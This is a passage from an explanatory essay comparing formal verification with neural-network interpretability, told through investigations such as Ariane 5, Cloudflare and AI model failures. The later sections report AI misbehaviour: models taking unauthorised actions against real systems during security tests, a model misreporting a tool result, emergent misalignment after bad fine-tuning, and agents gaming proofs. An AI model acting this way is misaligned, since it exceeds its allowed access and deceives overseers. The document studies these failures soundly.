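Only the correct explanation matches every column. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and redundant parts may take over on some inputs but not others. Until someone finds the right experiment, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, for example "either neuron is enough", instead of choosing one.

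A probe can detect something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to find. This is less likely if the probe is simple and is tested on new kinds of text. A very flexible method can fit almost anything. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching a proposed algorithm to a network's activations can, in general, find a match in a random network.

Some disagreements disappear at a more abstract level, as with the networks that learned modular addition. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models keep using much the same algorithm as they grow or train for longer, even when different components carry it out. This helps someone who wants to know the algorithm, but not someone who needs to know which components to change to repair a particular model.

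### Replies on behalf of the methods

Interpretability researchers have some advantages over the neuroscientists who scanned the salmon. Anyone with a network's weights can make a random version of it, often with no more computation than it takes to run the network once, whereas a neuroscientist can't make a copy of a mouse with the same anatomy and random wiring. Interpretability researchers can also try as many interventions as they have the computing power to run. So the false alarms from random networks are partly a sign that these researchers can catch their own errors, provided they run the checks routinely.

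The chip study also tested methods that are crude by today's standards. Jonas and Kording describe it as a test of the naïve use of classic techniques. They left each transistor stuck on in turn, used only three games and never controlled which instructions the chip was running. They had no equivalent of activation patching and didn't begin with a hypothesis, though they point out that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) adds that gradient-based methods, which measure how small changes inside a system affect its output, do not work on the original chip. It provides a version of the Atari console on which they do, so researchers can test modern methods on a complex machine they fully understand. Until such tests succeed, the best evidence for the newer methods comes from planted circuits, most of which are far simpler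 than a 1970s processor.

Another reply is that an explanation may not have to be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself treats explanations as simplified models built for purposes such as predicting what a network will do or changing its behaviour. Someone who wants only to predict the max network's output from x can use either neuron. A probe that catches a hidden harmful behaviour is useful even if the network never uses the information the probe reads. But showing that it is useful still requires comparing it with a probe on a random network, which can also beat guessing.

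A wrong explanation can also eventually lead to wrong predictions, because two explanations that agree on all the inputs so far can disagree on the next one. Suppose an unusual input switches on h₁ while x is 0, so the max network wrongly outputs 1. Someone who had settled on h₂ would have predicted 0, and would start looking for the fault in h₂, which was working correctly.

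## What does a formal proof leave out?

The proof of the withdrawal routine guarantees that the balance never drops below zero, yet two people can still overdraw the account. Suppose a couple share an account that holds 100, and each of them asks a different cash machine for 80 at the same moment. The bank runs the routine once for each request, and the steps happen to fall in this order:

| Step | First call | Second call | Stored balance |
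|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks that 80 ≤ 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | checks that 80 ≤ 100 | 100 |
| 3 | subtracts 80 | | 20 |
| 4 | | subtracts 80 | −60 |

Both calls checked the balance while it was 100, so both passed. The proof is still correct, but it applies only when the routine's precondition is true and nothing else changes the balance until the routine finishes. The specification assumed one caller at a time, but nobody wrote that assumption down, so nobody had a reason to check it.

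Another order of events hides the loss. If each call subtracts 80 from the 100 it read at the start, each stores a new balance of 20. The bank has then paid out 160 from an account that held 100, but its records show a balance of 20. Each call has met its postcondition, because 20 is 100 − 80 and isn't negative.

The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second call wait until the first has finished. The second call then reads a balance of 20 and refuses. Computer scientists have been able to prove things about overlapping programs since the 1970s, so a programmer who has thought of the problem can deal with it by proof, but nothing in the original proof shows that anything is missing.

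### Proofs about one way of using a program

A second call can cause trouble even when the calls don't overlap. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines OSS-Verify, a project in which Anthropic and a partner called Theorem had an AI agent prove that open-source software doesn't crash. The project's specifications were the short test programs that developers already keep for fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of random inputs. The agent worked through 239 of these test programs from 123 libraries, found hundreds of bugs, and produced proofs that cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes.

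Each proof is about the test program, though, and a test program usually makes one fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues show what this misses with a small library that hands out a block of data in pieces. Its test program opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof that this program never crashes would succeed. But the library has a bug. It limits each request to the total size of the block instead of the amount of data remaining. If the block holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second request passes the check because 40 is less than 64, and the library reads 16 bytes past the end of the block.

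Their remedy is a test program that can turn its input into any legal series of calls to the library, so a proof about it covers every program that uses the library properly. They have published such programs for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. Proofs about these programs are harder because the series can be any length and each call depends on what the earlier ones did.

In November 2025, thieves used a gap of this kind to steal funds from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as a set of programs. *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) is an account by Certora, which had verified some of the code in 2022. Certora had proved that users never held more shares in a pool of money than the pool had issued, and that nobody could create shares unless the pool's assets grew. Neither property covered rounding. The pool rounded down the amount a trader asked for before calculating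 the price. Rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 loses almost nothing, but rounding 1.9 down to 1 loses nearly half, so the attackers first drained the pool until its balances were tiny.

Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the bug. Swapping one currency for another and back should never leave a trader with more than they started with, and no operation should lower the value of a share. Both are easy to state and, like the lock, look obvious in hindsight.

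### What testers found in proved software

A few research teams have tested proved software thoroughly enough to see where bugs remain. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months studying three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing. The team found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they looked for protocol bugs in particular and mature systems without proofs have many of them.

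Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's layer treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, so the server crashed when it got only part of one. It also erased the old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data.

One crash did happen in proved code. A Verdi function ran out of memory when a computer that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover memory use, much as the withdrawal proof didn't cover other callers.

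IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. The server did filter out repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched the filter off by changing seven lines, the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement. A bank would probably want a definition that did, so that its server couldn't carry out a repeated withdrawal twice. Breaking a program on purpose to see whether its proof fails takes little effort and can reveal such gaps, and Fonseca's team built a tool that does it automatically.

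CompCert, the verified C compiler, went through a harsher test. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues described Csmith, a program they wrote that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If one compiler's result differs from the others, that compiler probably has a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM.

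Researchers testing CompCert found six bugs in its front end, which nobody had proved correct at the time. Two more came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. They also saw a handful of crashes. But they found no wrong code from the middle part of the compiler after about six years of processor time, though they had found bugs in that part of every other compiler. A reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* mentions that Csmith later found cases in which a newer CompCert stopped with an internal error, which is a nuisance for the user but doesn't produce a wrong program.

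AI-written proofs have held up similarly. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the April 2026 fuzzing of the replacement for the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean. In 105 million runs, the proved code had no memory errors. One of the two bugs found was in the code that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about. It didn't check the size stated in a file, so a 156-byte file could make it try to reserve several exabytes of memory.

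The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. Numbers on a 64-bit computer wrap around after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is that number, the sum is 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes.

The most heated dispute is over cryptographic software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof.

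Bhargavan (2026) gives Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. In February he wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputes this. Part of the disagreement is about whether a mistake in a specification counts as a bug in verified code. The distinction makes little difference to a user, who gets a wrong program either way. In an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, Bhargavan reports two specification errors in nine years, and more frequent bugs in the 1,800 lines of C that connect it to different computers.

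| Software | Bugs in specifications and proofs | Bugs in unproved code and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 2 | 14 |
| CompCert, 2011 | 2 | 6 |
| Lean version of zlib | 0 | 2 |
| Cryspen's libraries | 4 | 9 |

(The 14 include the crash in Verdi's proved function, which Fonseca and colleagues count with the connecting layer.)

These counts aren't failure rates, because the testers used different methods and looked for different things. But an engineer can use them to decide where to look when a proved system misbehaves. The fault is probably in the specification or in the few hundred or few thousand lines of code at the system's edges, which is far less to search than a list of neurons.

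That search still needs ordinary tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote formally verified security software, including an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. One routine packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof passed, and the team found the mistake only by comparing the output with published answers.

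The program that checks proofs can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and both Lean's own checker and an independent one accepted it, according to Openwall (2026). Three days later others had traced it to a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, and Lean (2026) released a fix. The independent checker did not have this bug, but it had a different one that a proof could exploit at the same time.

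A bug in the proof checker weakens the argument that nobody needs to trust the AI system that finds a proof, because that argument depends on the checker. An honest prover is unlikely to find such a bug by accident, but an AI system rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted might find one, so a second and third independent checker are worth having.

### Whether the model matches the world

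Verdi and CompCert run in environments that other engineers built and documented, yet their developers still made wrong assumptions about parts of them. In the guaranteed safe AI design, a verifier checks an AI system's actions against a safety specification and a world model, and that model also has to describe weather, bodies and people.

Andrew Dickson, one of the most detailed critics of formal proofs of AI safety, compares them with the checks on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked the lander's software for faults in the code, but the check didn't cover a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

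Dickson also objects that the design would have to describe harm, which is hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people who see it in the wrong context, and no rule about the photograph alone would catch that. Harm to the body is easier to define but very hard to predict. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that machines for making DNA should run only with a proof of safety. Dickson answers that knowing what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells.

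The simulation would also need the state of the body at the start, and mapping a millionth of one human brain took years and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, says he likes formal verification but thinks some advocates claim too much for it. Anyone who offers a proof about a world model still has to convince others that the model matches the world, so he thinks the design only moves the problem. He would rather ask directly which harms could happen and why. He also doubts that people would stop at AI that only builds formally verified tools, because someone could turn a capable tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next.

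Nora Ammann of ARIA published a response to both critics. Her main point is that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, suppose a heater must never take a room above 50 degrees. In its model, each minute of heating adds between 1 and 3 degrees, and the thermometer puts the starting temperature between 18 and 22. After nine minutes the room could be anywhere from 27 to 49 degrees. This is a poor forecast, but it is enough to prove that the limit holds. After ten minutes the worst case is 52, so before then the controller has to take a new reading or hand over to its backup.

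The assumed range has to be right, though. If a faulty heater can add 4 degrees a minute, nine minutes of heating from 22 degrees gives 58, and the proof doesn't cover that heater. The design includes a monitor to catch such mismatches. The guarantee holds only as long as the model is accurate, so one critic's objection that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee seems unfair.

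Her answer on DNA uses the same idea. The verifier would check whether any of the virus's proteins could interact with the proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in, without simulating a body. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to judge whether a sequence is dangerous. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others.

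Omohundro argues that engineers can choose a design that is easy to prove things about. Critics of formal verification often mention that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, which follows from Alan Turing's work on whether programs ever stop. Omohundro answers that engineers only have to verify the systems they design, not arbitrary programs. Locking the bank account is an example of such a design, because it prevents overlapping calls and nobody has to reason about them.

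He has also argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system really has must have a proof, which is too strong. The theorem covers only statements that are true in every situation that fits the axioms, and a particular program can run forever without any proof that it does. But an engineer who designs for provability doesn't need every true safety property to have a proof.

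The list of sequences is a good answer to Dickson on DNA. Hatfield-Dodds could still say that it moves the problem to the board, which has to judge what is harmful. But the board is in a much better position than a machine that has to decide immediately, because it can take months over a sequence and refuse when in doubt. The list would hinder researchers who need a sequence that isn't on it. Dickson's remaining objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. Omohundro accepts that the hardware needs protection against tampering, and this would take inspections as well as mathematics.

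There is no comparable list for a general-purpose assistant. Another participant in the debate gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to database servers on the internet. One request might trigger an unknown bug on a server. Even without considering people, proving that this can't happen would require an exact model of every system the program could reach.

Ammann largely agrees about the limits. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and recommends it for problems such as running power grids and supply chains. A critic who attended the workshop where the framework paper took shape complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood problems when asked whether the approach is feasible, and dangerous general AI when asked why it matters. This is a fair complaint about the advocacy, but Omohundro's stated aim is narrower.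 He wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, and most of the evidence from proved software is relevant to that aim.

### Code that nobody reads

The case for written systems also assumes that people keep understanding what they have written, but in large programs they often don't. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes how this happens. A programmer knows of a subtle condition that the code must preserve and records it, at best, in a comment. As the team grows, the comment gets lost, and people build parts that don't quite fit together. By the time anyone notices, the parts are so big that changing any of them is exhausting.

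*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort to formally verify parts of this heavily used library. The effort has found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities in the code, but it has found missing safety warnings, wrong safety comments and documentation that misdescribed what functions do.

Other software has fared worse. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that builds formal specifications for existing programs and searches them for sequences of events that break the rules. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. At the time of the paper, the team had reported 89, and developers had confirmed 68. The tool concentrates on code in which many things happen at once, as in the joint account, where a person reading one routine at a time is least likely to see the problem.

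AI systems now write much of the new code at software companies, and engineers no longer read all of it line by line. When a person wrote the refund bug into the shop program, at least that person knew what the new line was for. People could understand the code they haven't read, but they may never try.

Supporters of verification reply that checked specifications matter most when code is too long to read. A person who can't read 100,000 lines can still read a short statement of what the code must do. For example, the proof about the Lean version of zlib covers any file under a gigabyte, and a user can rely on it without reading the compression code. Nobody has to read the proofs either, and in OSS-Verify these typically run to about 600,000 lines.

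A checked specification also can't go out of date unnoticed, as a comment can. Cryspen reruns its proofs before accepting any change to the code, so a change that violates the specification causes a proof to fail. This is probably the best argument for written systems now that AI writes code, because the check doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

It does depend on AI systems being able to prove large programs correct, which has so far been much harder for them than proving small ones. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave AI agents 43 multi-module software projects with specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent fully solved 27. Ten projects went unsolved by any agent, whether the agents wrote the code themselves or received finished code and had only to prove it correct. The hardest specifications were often those that several modules must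 satisfy together, which are also the conditions that teams tend to lose track of. Newer models will probably do better.

Ye and colleagues also let the agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed mistakes that human reviewers had missed. This method works for specifications that contradict themselves, but an agent would have found nothing wrong with the withdrawal routine's specification, which was consistent.

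People can also weaken a specification on purpose. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that a team whose proof fails just before a release can either fix the code or weaken the specification until the proof passes, and weakening it looks like ordinary engineering judgement. The paper recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to the code. AI agents can similarly get a proof to pass by rewriting a program so that it trivially can't crash, so OSS-Verify penalises its agent for changing the software and logs every change for auditors.

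## What each approach can explain when a system fails

The four questions about a failure were where it arose, why it arose there, when it will happen again and whether a repair worked. They were easy to answer for a four-line shop program and hard to answer for a trained network. Real investigations are a fairer test of the two approaches, because large written systems are much harder to follow than the shop program, and researchers can now look inside a network instead of relying on test scores alone.

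### Ariane 5 and the number that didn't fit

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and CNES, the French space agency, set up an independent board to find out why. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) appeared about five weeks after the board began work. The investigators reasoned backwards from the explosion, and each step gives the reason for the one before:

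1. The rocket broke up because it was meeting the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, which tore the boosters away from the main stage.
2. It had turned to that angle because its engine nozzles had swung as far as they would go.
3. The nozzles had swung because the main computer was reading an error report as flight data and was correcting a deviation that had never happened.
4. The error report came from the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its computer had shut down, and the identical backup had done the same a twentieth of a second earlier.
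5. Both computers had shut down at an instruction that converts a 64-bit number into a 16-bit one, because the number was too large to fit.

A signed 16-bit number can be at most 32,767. The number that exceeded this limit, called the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. In simplified form, the line of code was

```
short_bias = convert_to_16_bits(bias)
```

and a protected version could have been

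```
if bias > 32767:  short_bias = 32767
otherwise:        short_bias = convert_to_16_bits(bias)
```

The developers had found seven variables that could cause this error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, which used almost the same unit and software, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

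Ariane 5 didn't need this part of the software, which aligned the unit before launch and produced meaningless results after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds so that a countdown halted in its last few seconds could restart without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch crews had used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown, but the developers kept the function, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked. It caused the failure about ten seconds before it would have switched itself off.

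The evidence for this chain is very strong. Searchers recovered both units near the launch pad, and investigators read the units' memory to find out what had happened as each one stopped. The code was consistent with the explanation, and a simulation using the real flight path reproduced the failure.

The investigation therefore answers the first three questions precisely. The failure arose at one conversion because the developers relied on a limit that held for an older rocket. It will happen on any flight where the number being converted exceeds 32,767 while the alignment code is running. The Inquiry Board recommended switching the code off at lift-off and simulating complete flights with as much real equipment as possible. The Board reported before anyone had made these repairs, but engineers could test a corrected unit in the simulation that had reproduced the failure.

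### What the inquiry left to judgement

The chain doesn't settle which link to call the cause. The overflow alone need not have destroyed the rocket. The Inquiry Board thought the computers could have kept sending their best estimates, but the specification required them to shut down after any error of this kind. It did so because the programme's engineers were used to guarding against random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. If each unit has a random fault on one flight in 1,000, and the faults are independent, both units will fail on one flight in a million. But both units ran the same software, so a number that stopped one would also stop the other.

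The supplier had only followed its specification, and several companies had agreed to omit Ariane 5's flight path from it. The source code contained no explanation for leaving three variables unprotected. Testers had planned to include the real units in the simulation of the whole flight, but in 1992 the project decided to use software stand-ins, and reviewers failed to notice what this left untested. The board blamed errors in the software's specification and design. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) re-examined the loss as a case study in system engineering, which covers much more than the program.

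The investigators also had to decide which oddities to ignore. From 22 seconds into the sequence, the hydraulic pressure in the system that steers the main engine's nozzle varied about ten times a second. The board judged this unrelated to the explosion, although nobody had fully explained it.

A formal proof that the unit met its specification would not have prevented the failure, because the specification required the shutdown and omitted Ariane 5's flight path. But a proof that the conversion never fails would have had to assume that the bias was at most 32,767, and someone preparing Ariane 5 could have compared that figure with the planned flight. The board wanted a mandatory statement of the limits within which each critical device works, which would provide much the same information without a proof.

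### Cloudflare's three-hour search

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025 the network began returning error pages on a large scale, and Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the failure the same day.

The pages appeared because the program that routes traffic crashed when it loaded a file listing more than 200 traits of web requests. A machine-learning model uses these traits to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The program had set aside memory for only 200, but the list was longer because the database query that produced it had returned duplicates. The query requested the columns of a table without specifying which database. This worked while only one database was visible to it, but at 11:05 engineers changed some permissions as part of a security improvement, which made a second database with the same columns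 visible.

The program detected that the file was too long and produced an error, but the code that received the error couldn't handle it and stopped everything.

Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size, but also that the system was using about 60 traits. The list must have more than tripled to pass the limit of 200. The diagnosis is still convincing, because the error message came from the code that checks the limit and traffic recovered when engineers put back an old file. But nobody outside the company can check how the list got so long.

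The chain of causes is short, but Cloudflare's staff took about three hours to find it. A new file went out every five minutes, and at first only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Internal faults don't usually behave this way, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on someone else's equipment, happened to go down too, so staff suspected an attack. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again.

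An older version of the routing program, which some customers still used, didn't crash. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that block bots turned real people away. The machine-learning model didn't cause this error. Written software can also give wrong answers without any sign of trouble.

Cloudflare can say that this failure would happen again whenever that program received a list of more than 200 traits. It can also say that the immediate repair worked, because its engineers tested the old file and saw the system recover before they sent the file everywhere. The wider repair is harder to judge. The company promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks what customers send, add more emergency switches and review how all the parts of the program handle errors. ThousandEyes, which analyses internet outages, notes that Cloudflare had another on 5 December. Fixing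 one fault for good can leave other bad assumptions in place, and people have to decide where to look for them.

They also have to decide what to change. The outage resulted from a combination of a permissions change, an imprecise query, a fixed limit, an unhandled error and a system that sends new files to every machine within minutes. If any one of these had been missing, it probably would not have happened, at least on this scale. But Cloudflare wants rapid updates because bots change their tactics quickly, so removing them would slow its response.

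### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku names a paper that its author didn't write

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to partly explain why language models make things up, a common mistake. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the Dallas example.

The researchers began with a name that belongs to no well-known athlete. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat, the model continued with "Pickleball". Training a network to predict text favours a guess here, because a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. When the researchers asked about Batkin in a chat, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of him. Further training had taught it to behave differently as an assistant.

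In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening in the model. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

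The same features helped explain a mistake that nobody had induced. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. As a simplified example of how this could produce the error, suppose the "can't answer" signal is 1 − k, where k is the strength of the known-name signal, and the model declines when the "can't answer" signal is above 0.5.

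| Question | k | 1 − k | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Batkin play? | 0 | 1 | Declines |
| Which sport does Jordan play? | 1 | 0 | Correct answer |
| Name a paper by Karpathy | 0.6 | 0.4 | Wrong answer |

The known-name signal seems to track whether the name is familiar, not whether the model knows the particular fact. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the signal strongly enough on the Karpathy question, the model declined to answer.

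This explains much of where and why the error arises. We can also roughly predict that the model will be most likely to invent things about people it has heard of but knows little about. We can't predict which names will cause trouble, though we can use the limit of 32,767 to predict which rocket flights will. The experiments changed the model's activations for one question at a time and didn't repair the model. The Jordan experiment suggests that permanently weakening the signal would make the model decline questions it can answer.

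The Karpathy graph, like the Dallas one, also comes from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight.

### Bad advice that spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, after further training on code with deliberate security holes, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model to find out why.

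The researchers first showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. They made sets of 6,000 questions in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. One copy, trained only on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. They scored every copy on 44 questions like that one, counting answers that showed intent to harm or control people or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Copies trained on correct answers scored zero or close to it.

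Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed. They ran the 44 questions through the model before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. Then they added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

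People can find convincing labels for features from random networks too, so the label proves little by itself. The experiments are better evidence. Adding the feature's direction to the ordinary GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the badly trained copies suppressed their misbehaviour. How much the feature's activation rose also perfectly separated the copies that misbehaved from those that didn't.

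Wang and colleagues think that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. This is plausible, and two other results support it. Misbehaviour also spread when they trained a model only by rewarding wrong answers, without showing it examples of them. Some of those models' written reasoning also included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

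One feature can't be the whole explanation, though. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Strengthening a sarcasm feature did lead to more factual errors. Different sets of bad advice led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature.

The repair took surprisingly few examples. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code, after which its score fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. With the same number of examples of correct health advice, it fell to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal even after longer training. The copy repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on good advice about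 an unrelated subject seems to have suppressed the general misbehaviour but left more of the original fault, which a developer who checked only the 44 questions would have missed.

The study also helps somewhat to predict when the failure will happen. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misbehaviour appeared once about a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at just 5%, when the misbehaviour score was still zero, so it might warn developers early. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the 44 questions but was more deceptive in other tests.

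All of this was easier than a real investigation. Wang and colleagues caused the failure themselves, so they knew from the start which training data was to blame and already had questions that reliably triggered it, whereas the Ariane 5 inquiry began with wreckage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these advantages, and add that the effects of a short, narrow round of training are likely to be among the most noticeable changes in the network.

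### Answers in the wrong language

The strongest 2026 case began with an unplanned failure. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into English descriptions. This happened before the model's public release, so it isn't an example of a failure in public use.

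The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. In one conversation, "Russian" kept appearing in the descriptions before the prompt had given any plausible clue. The word "vodka" came later, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They then took five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model switched to it, and the other languages hardly appeared.

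This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this kind.

Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong, so finding the faulty records matters more than any single description. The explanation goes from the symptom to an internal signal to a mistake in the data, which is close to what the Ariane investigators achieved. It isn't clear how much the internal evidence mattered, because an engineer who saw Russian replies to English questions might have searched the data for mismatched languages anyway. The descriptions did make the search more specific by showing that the model made an early guess about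 the user.

The case study ends once the data is found. To show that the bad records were the whole cause, someone would have to remove them, repeat the training and count the wrong-language replies. The case study also doesn't identify which English prompts would trigger the fault, and the clues were so subtle that a person reading a prompt would probably miss them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a second case from the same model, in which two methods agreed. They asked it a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculator tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph showed the same thing, with features for numbers ending in 91 outweighing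 a feature for those ending in 92. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't think it had planned to deceive. Their analysis explains where and why this misleading report arose, but not how often others will arise.

### Tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The tests used a made-up setting, and the models were told they had no internet access. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth. Two different things had gone wrong.

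The first was a misconfiguration. The testing company's environment left a route open to the real internet, and TechSpot mentions a misunderstanding between Anthropic and that company. Ordinary engineering can explain a fault like this. It arose in the network settings and can recur in any test environment that isn't properly sealed. An engineer can check the repair by trying to connect to the internet from inside. Even so, Anthropic needed two searches to find every affected test. The first, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of records. A later scan of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

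The open connection doesn't explain what the models did with it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, again took unauthorised actions in a separate test, where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. No setting was wrong in that test, so the models' conduct needs its own explanation.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, because they kept writing that they were. The records of the July incidents had not changed by September, but Anthropic had concluded that this explanation was too generous and that it should not have inferred what a model believed from what it wrote.

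The new diagnosis for Mythos 5 rests mainly on experiments. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with extra signs that the systems were real. In replays of one point in the incident, these signs raised the share in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route.

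Recent instructions had more influence than older ones. A reminder of the test's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when placed right before the next step, and in 40% when placed three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model becomes more likely to continue a course of action just because it has already started.

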